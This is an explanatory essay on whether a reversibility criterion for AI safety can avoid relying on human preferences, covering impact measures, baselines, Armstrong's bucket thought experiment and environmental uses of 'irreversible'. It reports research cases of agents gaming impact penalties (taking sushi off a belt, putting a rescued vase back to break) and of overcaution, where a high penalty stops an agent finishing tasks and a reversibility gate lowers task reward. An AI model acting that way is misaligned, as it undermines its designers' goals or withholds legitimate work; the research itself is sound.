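# Whether a reversibility criterion for AI safety can be free of human values

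## What does it mean to undo a change, and why does the answer depend on the description?

A reversibility criterion is a rule that steers an artificial intelligence (AI) system away from changes that nobody could later undo. Most versions come from work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them) learns to maximize a numerical reward. Designers write the reward, and problems arise when they leave out something that matters. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way and the reward depends only on where the box ends up, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they would then need penalties for shorted sockets, damaged walls, and an open-ended list of other side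 effects.

A side effect is a change that the task did not require, such as a vase broken along the way. A general rule against irreversible changes would prohibit many side effects without anyone having to list them.

The case for such a rule rests on how people correct machines. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats reward design as a game of many rounds, in which the designers supply a reward, the agent acts on it, and the designers see what went wrong and supply a better one. A factory robot that drives to the wrong place wastes one round, but if it wrecks an expensive machine, the loss carries over into every later round because even a perfect reward will not bring the machine back. The paper calls correction "futile" in such cases. An agent that avoids irreversible changes lets the designers correct its mistakes even when its goal is wrong in a way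 they did not foresee.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, noted that learning algorithms tended to assume an agent could always get from any state to any other. Most physical machines would break before exploring enough to learn anything, so the two researchers limited the agent to policies (rules for choosing actions) that leave it able to return to earlier states. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a small puzzle that tests for irreversible side effects and suggested a "reversibility regularizer", a term in the reward that discourages actions the agent cannot undo.

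### Impact measures and baselines

A flat ban on irreversible changes would go too far. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that has to make an omelette, which it cannot do without breaking eggs. Researchers therefore usually put a price on change. An impact measure is a number for how much the agent's action changes the world, and the designers subtract it from the reward. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form, slightly simplified here, as

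R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, R_spec is the reward the designers wrote, bₜ is a baseline state, d measures how far sₜ deviates from bₜ, and λ is the weight on that deviation. With a suitable λ, the penalty outweighs the few seconds an agent saves by walking through a vase, but not the whole reward for the omelette.

Choosing a baseline is difficult because the obvious candidate, the agent's starting state, can give the agent a reason to interfere with what others do. In a toy sushi restaurant that Krakovna and colleagues programmed, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, that can't be undone, so an agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt. Two of the three kinds of penalty they tried with this baseline produced that interference. The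 third did not, but only because the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did.

An alternative is the inaction baseline, which is the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, instead compare with a world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. To make that comparison well defined, they propose sending the "on" signal through a noisy medium, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. With an inaction baseline, the agent has no reason to touch the sushi. But the baseline works badly when the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a moving belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent can lift it off the belt, collect the reward, and then put it back to bring the world closer to the baseline.

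Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove this motive. The agent compares each action with doing nothing at that same moment, so it is penalized once for the rescue and gains nothing by reversing it. But doing nothing can itself be harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. The stepwise baseline also removes the motive to undo an action when that would prevent harm. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent opens the front door on its way to the shops, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty. Lindner and colleagues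 regard the choice of baseline as an unsolved problem.

Whichever baseline the designers choose, they must also define what counts as a difference from it. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a spinning fan is a constantly changing environment if the description includes the angle of the blades, but an unchanging one if it includes only that the fan is on.

### A definition of reversibility

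Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, under any policy, that the agent returns to its earlier state within K steps. If chance plays no part in the environment, this probability is always 1 or 0. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, estimate a similar probability while the agent learns. Each time the agent leaves a state, the program records 1 if it returns within K steps and 0 if it doesn't, and keeps a running average. This average measures how often the agent tends to return, whereas the 2021 definition measures how likely it could be to return under the policy best suited to doing so.

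Both also require a return to exactly the same state. That is reasonable in the usual test environments. In CliffWalking, one of the two that Sorstkins and colleagues use, the state is just the square the agent stands on, because whoever programmed the grid decided that nothing else could vary. An office comes with no such list of what can vary, so the definition also needs to specify what counts as the same state.

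That part is a coarse-graining. Armstrong and Levinstein use the term for a partition of the possible worlds into cells, where any two worlds in one cell count as the same. Write f(s) for the cell that contains state s. Then:

**An action that takes the world from s to s′ is reversible under f, within K steps and with probability p, if some policy available to the agent then reaches, within K steps and with probability at least p, a state s″ with f(s″) = f(s).**

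An action that never leaves the cell counts as reversible, because s″ may be s′ itself. An "available" policy may use only what the agent can observe or has on record, and the probability covers everything the agent does not know, including the exact state s if the agent did not record it. Without this restriction, a sequence of moves that happens to restore the old state would count as a way back, even though the agent has no way to identify it. If f gives every state its own cell and the agent knows everything, the definition reduces to the one in Grinsztajn and colleagues. Designers who prefer a different baseline b can replace f(s) with f(b).

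The level of description is the set of features that f records and how finely it records them. Two extreme choices of level make the criterion useless.

If f puts every state in a single cell, then f(s″) = f(s) for any two states. Every action then counts as reversible, even demolishing a city, so the criterion rules nothing out.

If f has one cell for every microstate, meaning every complete arrangement of the world's particles, then to undo anything the agent would have to put every particle back, including those in its own memory and in the air its motors have warmed. No available policy does this. Stuart Armstrong (2019) accepts in *Reversible changes* that, with a tiny set of exceptions, all actions are irreversible. Even standing still fails the test, since the air goes on moving. A ban on irreversible actions would then forbid everything, and a penalty that depended only on whether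 the agent could return to the earlier state would be the same for lifting a cup as for burning down a library. Naiff and Goel (2023) observe in *Low-impact agency* that any action changes the world in an enormous number of ways at the atomic level, most of them insignificant. A usable f lies somewhere between the extremes.

### Why a finer description makes undoing harder

A description f is finer than a description g if any two states that share a cell under f also share one under g. Each cell of g is then a union of cells of f.

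*Claim.* With K, p and the available policies held fixed, any action that is reversible under f is reversible under every coarser partition g.

*Proof.* Since the action is reversible under f, some available policy reaches a state s″ with f(s″) = f(s), within K steps and with probability at least p. Consider any run in which it succeeds. The states s″ and s share a cell under f, so they share one under g, and g(s″) = g(s). Every run that succeeds under f therefore succeeds under g, no later than the same step. The probability of success under g is at least as high as under f, and so at least p. The same policy does the job. ∎

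Equivalently, an action that is irreversible under a coarse description is also irreversible under any finer one. But an action can be reversible under the coarse description g and irreversible under the finer description f, as the example of the pack of cards below shows. Designers who merge cells can therefore add actions to the permitted list but never remove them, and splitting cells has the opposite effect.

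Graded definitions follow the same pattern. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, an essay on the Effective Altruism website, defines the reversibility of a decision as the reciprocal of the direct cost of returning to the earlier state. Every route back into a cell of f also leads into the larger cell of g that contains it, so the lowest cost of returning under g is no higher than under f. For large environments, Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving the agent credit for reaching states similar to the old one, as measured by some distance. Requiring exact return is the special case in which any two distinct states are infinitely far apart. Using a distance avoids sharp boundaries between cells, but the designers still have to decide which differences add to it.

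### A shuffled pack of cards

An agent picks up a pack of cards and shuffles it. Can it undo the shuffle?

If f records only that a stack of 52 cards lies on the table, the agent can return the world to its old cell by squaring up the pack and putting it down.

If f also records the order of the cards, undoing the change means restoring the old order, which is one of 52! possible orders, or about 8 × 10⁶⁷. An agent that noted the order beforehand can restore it in a few minutes, but one that didn't can only guess. If it tried a billion different orders every second for 13.8 billion years, the age of the universe, it would try about 4 × 10²⁶ of them and have a roughly 5 in 10⁴² chance of finding the old one.

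Between these two lies a description that records only the sequence of red and black. It has about 5 × 10¹⁴ cells, and the same tireless agent would run through all of them in under six days. With a time limit of a week the shuffle is reversible at this level even without a record, although the agent would never know at which moment it had succeeded. (The definition counts a state the agent merely passes through. If it had to stop in the right cell, it would need the record again.)

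Finally, let f record the exact position and wear of every card. Shuffling bends the fibres and rubs off a little of the coating. An agent that has no tool for putting molecules back can never restore the pack under this description, even with a record of where each molecule used to be.

Some descriptions cannot be ranked from coarse to fine. Suppose one partition records only the order of the cards and another records only their condition. Sorting the old pack restores the order but leaves the wear, while replacing it with a new pack restores the condition but not necessarily the order. Neither partition is finer than the other, so we cannot use the claim above to rank them.

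### What the agent has to work with

With the partition held fixed, whether a change can be undone still depends on the agent's means, such as the written record of the order or physical reach. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, isolated the effect of reach in simulated robot tasks where nobody resets the scene after a failure. In one task, a robot arm pushes an object around a table and cannot retrieve it if it falls off the edge. Moving the targets closer to the edge raised the share of test runs that ended in an unrecoverable state from 0.10 to 0.95. They then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended in an unrecoverable state. Both versions used the same coarse description of recovery. The scene had to return to a set of starting states relevant to the task, which need not include the exact former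 state.

Whether a software agent has the means to undo a change depends largely on records and permissions. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) call a restoration exact only if someone recorded the prior state in full, the agent has the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state.

Their definition of "exact" depends in turn on a declared list of features. For Git, a program that tracks versions of files, the list includes the latest saved version on the branch, the changes waiting for the next save, the working files, and the markers of an unfinished merge. It leaves out internal logs and timestamps. When they saved a version in the middle of a merge and then ran the documented undo command, everything on the list came back except the merge markers, so the undo would be exact only if the list omitted those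 markers.

A further test, on the database program SQLite, raises the problem of baselines again. The agent creates a table, somebody else adds a row to it, and the agent then undoes its own action by deleting the table. This also deletes the other person's row, yet by the declared list the database now matches its starting state perfectly.

Engineers can find out what an agent can reach, what it has on record and what it has permission to change, and they can fix K and p in advance, but they can't find the partition by inspection. Waghmare and Sufi declared theirs for two well-understood programs, and the programmers of grid worlds chose theirs when they designed the grid. Designers may not keep control of that choice. Lindner and colleagues warn that an advanced system might do better by changing the features in which it represents the world, and its designers would then have no control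 over how fine those features are. An agent working in a house or an economy needs some f before a rule against irreversible change can distinguish between its actions, which leaves open who or what should choose f.

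## Why might only human preferences settle whether something has been restored?

One answer is that f has to come from people's preferences, because no physical fact makes some differences important and others trivial. Armstrong argued for this in August 2019 with a thought experiment. A robot has to get to the far side of a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands at the edge, and its balance of salts differs slightly from the pool's. The fastest route is straight through the pool, but the robot would kick the bucket in on the way. The question is whether it could undo that.

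Armstrong argues that whether a robot can restore a bucket of water depends on what people care about. If they care only about roughly how much water the bucket holds, the robot can refill it from the pool. If they care about the exact balance of salts, restoring it takes a lot of hard work. If they care about the particular molecules, the water cannot be restored. He then describes three buckets that would look alike to the robot. One holds plain water, another holds water carefully balanced for an industrial process, and the third holds water from the last bath a woman's adored husband took before he died.

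Suppose the pool holds 50,000 litres of water with 4 g of salt per litre, and the bucket holds 10 litres with 5 g per litre. After the kick, the robot refills the bucket from the pool. The new water contains about 40 g of salt and the old water had 50 g, so the robot stirs in another 10 g. It must have recorded the old concentration to do this, and with a mixture of several salts it would have to match each one. The original water is now spread through the pool. About 2 millilitres of it are back in the bucket, and no equipment can separate the rest from the other water.

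| What the description records | What restores the bucket | Whose concerns it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Refilling it from the pool | People who want plain water |
| Volume and salt | Refilling it and adding about 10 g of salt | Also the factory |
| Volume, salt and which water it is | Nothing | Also the widow |

### The argument in steps

Armstrong's post is informal, but its argument fits into four numbered steps.

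1. The physical facts are the same in all three cases.
2. The right verdict on kicking the bucket is not the same in all three.
3. A measure that uses only those physical facts gives one verdict for all three.
4. Any such measure is therefore wrong in at least one case.

A measure that depends only on the shared facts gives a single value, so it cannot match verdicts that differ. Krakovna made this point in a comment on Armstrong's post, saying that without information about preferences, a measure cannot distinguish water with sentimental value from water without it. Armstrong called this an excellent summary.

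He concludes that only human preferences distinguish the three cases, so any workable measure must include some of them, though not all. Step 4 by itself establishes only that x leaves out something that matters. Whether the missing thing has to be a preference depends on how much of the world x covers.

### The factory and the widow's brain

The three cases differ physically beyond the poolside, even if the bucket, the pool and the kick are identical. In one, a factory's process fails if the water has 4 g of salt per litre instead of 5. In another, the widow's brain holds memories of her husband and of what is in the bucket. If minds depend on brains, as is commonly held, people cannot want different things without some physical difference as well. The claim that the physical facts are the same in all three cases is therefore true only of the poolside, and designers can build a measure that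 covers more than that.

Covering more helps in the factory example, because a program that predicts far enough ahead will find a stopped production line in one future and a running one in the other, without needing to know what anyone wants. Donald Hobson, another commenter, replied to Armstrong with a physical argument based on knock-on effects of this kind.

The widow is a harder case. If the robot refills the bucket before she comes back and she never finds out, her life goes on as it would have, so predicting later events reveals nothing to penalize. Some people would conclude that she has lost nothing. Those who disagree can point to little that sets her bucket apart except its history and the state of her brain.

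Designers could make the measure sensitive to her brain because it is the physical form of her attachment. The measure would then use information about what a person wants, as Armstrong said it must. Or they could have it treat her neurons like any other matter. Her attachment would then count no more than the arrangement of the gravel beside the pool, and the measure would give the right result only by luck.

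Armstrong can still make a weaker version of the argument, which has to assume that physical facts, described without reference to what anyone wants, do not reliably separate the cases. That assumption is plausible for the widow, but logic alone cannot establish it. Somebody might yet find a physical quantity that tracks what people care about well enough for a robot to use.

The poolside setting may also offer clues about what people value. One reader of the post observed that people face the robot's problem too, and get by on rules of thumb. Hardly anyone keeps a precious thing in a cheap-looking container, in other people's way, with nobody watching it. If somebody does, the reader added, that is too bad for the careless owner. Armstrong made a similar point in a later post, *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, where he noted that people rarely put precious vases on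 unsafe conveyor belts. He proposed placing an agent in simulated worlds where things were already going acceptably, so that it could learn which side effects to avoid from what usually happens there.

In practice, the three buckets would often look different. The widow would probably put a lid on hers and take it indoors. But such clues work because people treat the things they care about differently from the things they don't, so a robot that relies on them is learning about people's preferences indirectly. And if the widow did leave her bucket by the pool, the water, once lost, could not be recovered, even if she had been careless.

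### Does the right verdict differ?

The plain water and factory water cases are enough for the argument, which requires only two cases with different correct verdicts. The widow's case also shows that a substitute can be unacceptable even when no property of the water itself explains why.

Psychologists have evidence that people think this way about some objects. Hood and Bloom's *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008) reports that young children were less willing to accept an identical replacement for an object they were attached to than for a favourite toy. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, the children saw a "copying machine", really a conjurer's cabinet with an accomplice behind it. A quarter of them refused to let the machine copy the thing they took to bed every night, and most of those who agreed wanted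 the original back. In a second study, children often valued a possession of Queen Elizabeth II above an identical copy, but did not do this with another kind of valuable object.

Adults disagree about when a copy is an acceptable replacement. *Individualism and the Extended-Self* describes an experiment in which about 240 people in the United States and India imagined a machine that makes exact copies of any object. People in the two countries differed in how they valued authentic objects. A robot that applied one rule about duplicates everywhere would therefore suit some owners better than others.

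These findings also affect what the description f has to record. Water molecules of the same kind carry no individual marks, so if a machine filled a second bucket with an exact physical replica of the bath water, even the finest description of the contents would put both buckets in the same cell. The widow would still want the original, and to respect that preference, f has to include where the water came from.

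Anyone who objects that the widow is being irrational, and that a robot needn't give weight to her attachment, has decided which preferences count, and that decision doesn't follow from the physical facts. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna retold the story of the bucket and said she was not sure how much she liked the example, although she accepted the general point that a measure without any preference information would be difficult or impossible to make useful.

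### Leaving the bucket alone anyway

If a measure must treat all three buckets the same way, perhaps it could always err on the side of caution. The robot would go round the pool, and the only loss would be a little time.

Some familiar tests give the same verdict whatever the bucket contains. One, which Krakovna (2019) uses in *Measuring side effects*, is whether the objective made the disruption necessary. Kicking the bucket is unnecessary if there is a path round the pool, and necessary if there is no other path. In the second case, losing the widow's water counts as necessary, just like breaking eggs to make an omelette.

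In an edit to his post, Armstrong replied to the cautious proposal that avoiding everything that could have a large irreversible impact for *some* utility function amounts to doing nothing. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are. For example, a footstep might permanently scatter a patch of dust. A utility function that gives a high score only to worlds where that dust stays in place would rate the step as a disaster. A similar function can be written for any action, so the rule forbids every action.

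This is correct for the rule as Armstrong states it, but "leave this bucket alone" is a much narrower rule. Turner said in the comments that not kicking the bucket carried no real risk, as part of a broader reply that his own measure does not depend on working out what people care about. Armstrong conceded the point for this setup, but replied that a robot sometimes has to kick the bucket, or its equivalent in another task, and that a robot that will never do so is unable to act.

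After this concession, the dispute is about why the robot should be cautious. If it avoids the bucket because somebody might care about the bucket, it should avoid disturbing the dust for the same reason. To protect buckets and ignore dust, the designers need a reason to think people are more likely to care about buckets. They clearly have one, but it comes from their knowledge of people.

The robot could also treat all three buckets the same way by stopping to ask, which works because the person who answers supplies the missing preferences. But asking interrupts people. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs in which AI agents did ordinary work with no attack under way, and found that their safeguard would have paused for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data would have paused 1,895 times, so the more elaborate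 safeguard did not reduce interruptions.

### Degrees of caution

Most impact measures penalize change rather than ban it, so Armstrong's reply about doing nothing does not apply to them directly. If g is what the robot gains by taking the shortcut and λd is the penalty for kicking the bucket, the robot kicks it when g is greater than λd. The penalty for scattering a patch of dust may be tiny, in which case the robot can still walk.

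However, the graded penalty does not distinguish between the three buckets. If d depends only on facts they share, λd is the same for each, whatever the value of λ. How much this matters depends on the stakes. Suppose one bucket in fifty is precious, and kicking a precious one does 100 units of harm.

- **If the shortcut is worth 1 unit,** a robot that always kicks ends up 1 unit worse off per bucket on average, since it gains 1 and does an average of 2 units of harm. A robot that always goes round gains and loses nothing. One that could recognize the precious buckets would gain 0.98. Constant caution costs less than the shortcut is worth, which most owners would accept.
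- **If the shortcut is worth 50 units,** perhaps because something is on fire across the pool, always kicking yields 48 per bucket and always going round still yields nothing. A robot that could recognize the precious buckets would get 49. Constant caution is now the expensive mistake.

A penalty of 2, the average harm per kick, gives the better of the two uniform policies in both situations. So a graded measure can be sensible even if it treats all buckets alike. But the 2 comes from multiplying how often people treasure a bucket by how much they mind losing it, both of which are about preferences. Krakovna also used a fire as her example, saying in her comment on the post that the designers could set a low weight on the penalty when the robot's goal is to put out a fire at the other end of the pool. She explained that the weight represents how much the bucket's contents matter relative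 to the goal, and Armstrong agreed.

Designers could instead look for λ by trial. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering it until the agent behaves effectively, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough. In their grid worlds, finishing the task earned a reward of 1 and incurred a penalty of λ, because the agent could pursue no other goals once the episode had ended. When λ was above 1, the penalty exceeded the reward, so the agent never finished. Excessive caution had led to the complete inaction that Armstrong described. When λ was small, the agent began to cause side effects in a puzzle where it could push a crate irretrievably into a corner.

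Between those settings, the method worked well without the designers telling the agent which side effects to avoid. They still had to recognize effective behaviour and a bad side effect when they saw them, which is easy with one crate in a small grid. The procedure also produces a single λ for everything the agent does, so if two buckets have the same d, tuning λ cannot make the robot spare one and kick the other.

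Outside grid worlds, uniform caution can have serious drawbacks. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a gate for AI agents that handle simulated customer requests. Before an agent changes a record, the gate searches for a sequence of actions that would undo the change and scores how fully it would do so, from 0 to 1. If the search fails or the score is below 0.80, the gate blocks the change. They ran six language models, most of them small, on airline, retail and telecoms tasks.

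With the gate, the average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, the four models that did worst without the gate gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points. On retail tasks, the gate cut the score of one of the stronger models, gpt-oss-120B, from 0.455 to 0.213. Task reward leaves out any harm that the gate prevented, so these figures do not settle whether the caution was worthwhile, but they do suggest that it can reduce task performance. Kang and colleagues say the losses may have occurred because reversibility is a poor fit for what a business requires, though they have not established this.

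### Vocabulary as a partial choice of preferences

A reader commenting on Armstrong's post observed that in a real computer system, the programmers seem to settle the matter in advance by deciding which features of the world the system represents. If they leave out salt, the system has no salt level to restore. The reader concluded that choosing which features to represent is already a partial choice among preferences, because it makes some preferences impossible to express, even though it may look like a neutral description of what exists. Armstrong replied that this was his own argument.

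Let u be a utility function, and say that a description f can express u if u(s) = u(s′) whenever f(s) = f(s′). That is, u gives the same score to any two states that f treats as the same. A description that records only volume treats a full bucket at 5 g per litre the same as a full bucket at 4 g per litre. The factory's preference scores those two buckets differently, so this description cannot express it. The designers cannot fix this later using the same features. They can adjust λ, or have the robot learn from people's feedback how much each feature matters, but the robot cannot learn a weight for a feature it does not have.

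If a measure weights its features, designers can include salt and give it a weight of zero, so including it doesn't settle whether salt matters. A plain reversibility criterion has no weights, so the robot must restore everything that f records. If f records salt, the robot must restore the salt content even in a bucket of plain water. Choosing which features to record therefore settles nearly all of the preferences in a plain criterion, but only some of them in a weighted measure, where designers also choose the weights.

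This argument rules out a vocabulary that lies between the two extremes (one cell for everything and one cell for each microstate) and treats all possible preferences alike. It does not show that designers need to *know* people's preferences to choose a vocabulary. They might leave out salt because the robot has no sensor for it, and that choice would still exclude the factory's preference, even though nobody intended it to.

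Current systems for AI agents contain choices of this kind. Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes by how far someone can undo them. One class, R2, is for actions that leave a limited difference but one acceptable to the person or program the agent acts for. Many of the tools that agents use carry hints under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to outside software, about whether a tool only reads data, is destructive, or reaches the outside world. When Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes, no combination produced R2, so all 13 of the R2 tools they could compare ended up in other classes. The hints cannot express that someone finds the remaining difference acceptable.

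A richer vocabulary still leaves much to judgement. Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI's help and agreed with the project's draft labels on 75. Some disagreements came from different assumptions about whether it matters that outsiders saw the change and who could carry out the recovery.

Kang and colleagues' gate relies on a list of actions that a human curator writes. If an action cannot be reversed but can be compensated for, its score is w(1 − w_loss), where w is the curator's confidence in the entry and w_loss represents what stays lost, such as a cancellation fee. Even when the curator is fully confident (w = 1), the gate blocks any action with a w_loss above 0.2. They also wrote a version that asks the user for consent, but they report comparative results only for the one that refuses outright. With that version, a customer who would gladly pay the fee gets the same refusal as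 one who would not.

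## Is "irreversible" a description or a value judgement?

Because the choice of features favours some preferences over others, writers on AI safety often call a category such as "side effect" value-laden. The word can stand for three different claims:

1. **A claim about motive.** People use the category because of what they care about.
2. **A claim about meaning.** The category contains an evaluation, so anyone who applies it is partly judging something to be good or bad.
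3. **A claim about learning.** Neither a person nor a machine can reliably apply the category without detailed information about what people want.

Doctors measure blood pressure because they care about preventing strokes, so the claim about motive is true of blood pressure. The claim about meaning is false of it, because a reading of 135 millimetres of mercury is a fact about how hard the blood pushes on the artery walls. The claim about learning is also false, because an automatic cuff can take that reading without any information about what the patient wants.

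The label "high blood pressure" depends more on people's values. In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered their threshold for it from 140 over 90 to 130 over 80. A patient whose upper reading was 135 now had the condition, although nothing in her arteries had changed. Where to put the threshold depends partly on how the benefits of earlier treatment compare with its burdens. Once the number is set, a blood pressure monitor can apply it as easily as the old one, so a machine can use a threshold even when people's values determine it.

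Whether a word expresses a value judgement is also a separate question from whether applying it requires information about what people value. To call milk spoiled is to judge it unfit to drink, but a sensor that measures acidity could identify most spoiled milk. Calling an old ticket stub a keepsake passes no judgement on it, but you can't tell that it is one by inspecting the stub, because that depends on its owner's attachment.

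The claim about learning matters most for a reversibility criterion. If values only motivate the choice of f, people can choose it once and a machine can apply it from then on. But if no short list of features captures what people mean by "restored", the machine needs a good deal of information about what they want.

### What a machine cannot learn from facts alone

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a category value-laden if an agent would need a lot of complicated information about human goals and desires to identify it reliably. His definition appears in *Value-laden*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment.

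Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that has to cure cancer without important side effects. If the cure raises a patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, that probably matters little. If it raises her serotonin by 5% and significantly changes her emotional state, most people would call that important. A rule that ignores changes below some fixed percentage cannot distinguish the two cases, since both changes are 5%. He adds that even an AI that understood both chemicals well might need a long further description to tell which changes count as "important".

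This comparison is imperfect because an AI could tell the two changes apart by measuring the size of their consequences, without knowing what anyone wants. A good model of human biology would predict that the extra serotonin changes how the patient feels and behaves, while the extra thyroid-stimulating hormone changes little else.

The difficulty returns when the consequences are similar in size. One cure might permanently change patients' taste in food, and another might permanently dull their affection for their families. Each would alter thousands of later choices. A model could predict all of them, but its predictions would not show that the loss of affection is worse.

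Training examples may not supply the missing information either. In another case from Arbital, programmers teach an AI the category "person" with examples such as rocks, shoes, cats and three named people. They don't think to include a brain frozen in the hope of later revival. By many simple physical measures, a frozen brain is more like a rock than a living person, so the simplest category that fits the examples will probably exclude it. People who want to protect anything that might be a thinking being would want the AI to include it, but that concern played no part in classifying the earlier examples.

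"Restored" could fail in the same way. Suppose a household robot learns from examples that a new light bulb, a refilled soap dispenser and a repainted wall all count as restoration. It could not tell from those examples that a new goldfish does not restore the old one. The robot could learn to predict very accurately whether it can return to a given cell of f without learning anything about which f its owners would accept.

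### What environmental scientists mean by the word

Philosophers had already examined the word "irreversible" because environmental policy relies on it heavily. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes its thermodynamic, medical and economic senses. For each, he asks what kind of thing it applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly evaluative.

In the thermodynamic sense, a process is irreversible if it increases total entropy, as when milk mixes into coffee. Nearly every real process does this, whether or not anyone considers the change bad. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) treat this sense as descriptive but hold that the word is not neutral in environmental research, and they cite Manson in support of both views.

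Medical and economic uses of "irreversible" depend on people's concerns in different ways. A doctor who calls nerve damage irreversible usually means that the patient will not regain some function, such as feeling in a hand. This coarse description leaves out whether the same cells come back, and doctors choose it because patients care about using their hands. Economists call an investment irreversible if the investor cannot recover the cost, as with an office computer that resells for much less than it cost. The gap between the two prices is a fact, and stating it passes no judgement on the computer. But the resale price depends on what buyers want, so the gap already reflects their preferences.

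Buhr and colleagues also studied how scientists use the word. They read 996 articles in full and found 91 on human-caused environmental change in which irreversibility or reversibility played a substantial part. Only about a quarter of the 91 defined the term, although more than half used it as a main criterion or category. Many of the articles also made recommendations or warned of harm. Buhr and colleagues conclude that "irreversible" has become what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does.

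This is a claim about meaning, and the review supports it only in part. When scientists call a change irreversible, they are often warning people, but a purely descriptive sentence can also serve as a warning. For example, "The brakes have failed" is alarming because listeners already want the car to stop.

Some definitions in the review contain no value judgement. In its latest glossary, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls a changed state irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". If an ice sheet would take 5,000 years to grow back, its loss is irreversible on a timescale of a century but reversible on one of 100,000 years, and neither classification implies that the ice sheet is valuable.

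Somebody still has to choose the timescale. Buhr and colleagues mention two influential studies that distinguish a "political" horizon of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. They also warn that scientists who call the melting of ice reversible because it could refreeze over geological time treat the species that die out in the meantime as dispensable. The calculation is factual once the timescale is fixed, but the choice of timescale determines whose losses it includes.

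Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, build people's concerns into the definition itself. For them, a change is irreversible *for* some party, which may be one person or all of humanity. It must meet three conditions:

- The party can expect the effects to last for its lifetime or longer.
- The party cannot undo the effects and cannot acquire the means to do so.
- The effects destroy something that the party has reason to consider irreplaceable, or create something that it has reason to consider without functional equivalent.

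They give the example of 99-year leases that the Tanzanian government granted to foreign investors. Such a lease may be reversible for the country, but it outlasts the life of a farmer who used the land.

Pols and Romijn define irreversible harm separately from irreversible change, because some permanent changes, such as an education, are improvements. Calling a change irreversible does not imply that it is bad. But nobody can apply their definition without knowing what the party values. If engineers rebuilt the Eiffel Tower after its destruction, people who valued it only as a viewing platform would have a substitute, but people who valued that particular tower would not. The phrase "has reason to" makes the definition even harder to apply, since a survey could show what people consider irreplaceable but not whether they have good reason to.

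Their definition also differs from the usual AI definitions in whose abilities it considers. An AI agent might delete a family's photographs while keeping a copy that only it can restore. The deletion is reversible given the agent's abilities, but if its operators then shut it down, the family may have no way to get the photographs back.

### "Serious or irreversible damage"

The word "irreversible" has practical consequences in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states are not to cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. To apply the principle, governments need to know what "irreversible" adds to "serious".

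Read literally, "irreversible" covers far too much. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. If somebody plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, the working time is gone for good. He concludes that whether an act is irreversible depends on how people characterize it, and that the narrowest characterization makes every act irreversible. This is the problem of the finest partition, which he reached through environmental law.

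On a coarser reading, "irreversible" means that nobody can restore the former conditions at a bearable cost. The principle would then cover even trivial damage if it was permanent, such as the loss of a wisdom tooth or a very small forest without wildlife, which Sunstein says call for no special precautions. If readers exclude such cases by taking "irreversible" to mean "permanent and grave", the word adds nothing to "serious". Sunstein observes that if permanence matters only because it makes a harm bigger, a special principle for irreversible harm would not be very distinctive.

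He offers two ways to give "irreversible" a distinct meaning. One, from economics, concerns lost options. If officials do not yet know how valuable an old redwood forest will be, it is worth paying something to delay logging until they know more. Permanence matters because it prevents people from acting on what they later learn.

This reading does not always favour caution about the environment. Money that a country spends on cutting emissions is also gone, and a move away from fossil fuels may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has its own irreversible risks. When both courses of action close off options, officials cannot choose between them on irreversibility alone and have to compare the likelihood and size of the losses.

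Sunstein's other reading comes from environmental ethics and concerns the loss of something distinctive. People may value a wild river for its origins and history, in which case an artificial watercourse is not an adequate replacement. Sunstein means that people do not regard money or another good as the same kind of thing as what was lost. He does not mean that such things have infinite value, since people give up only so much to protect them. As with the widow's bucket, measuring the flow, chemistry and fish would not reveal the difference between the river and the artificial watercourse.

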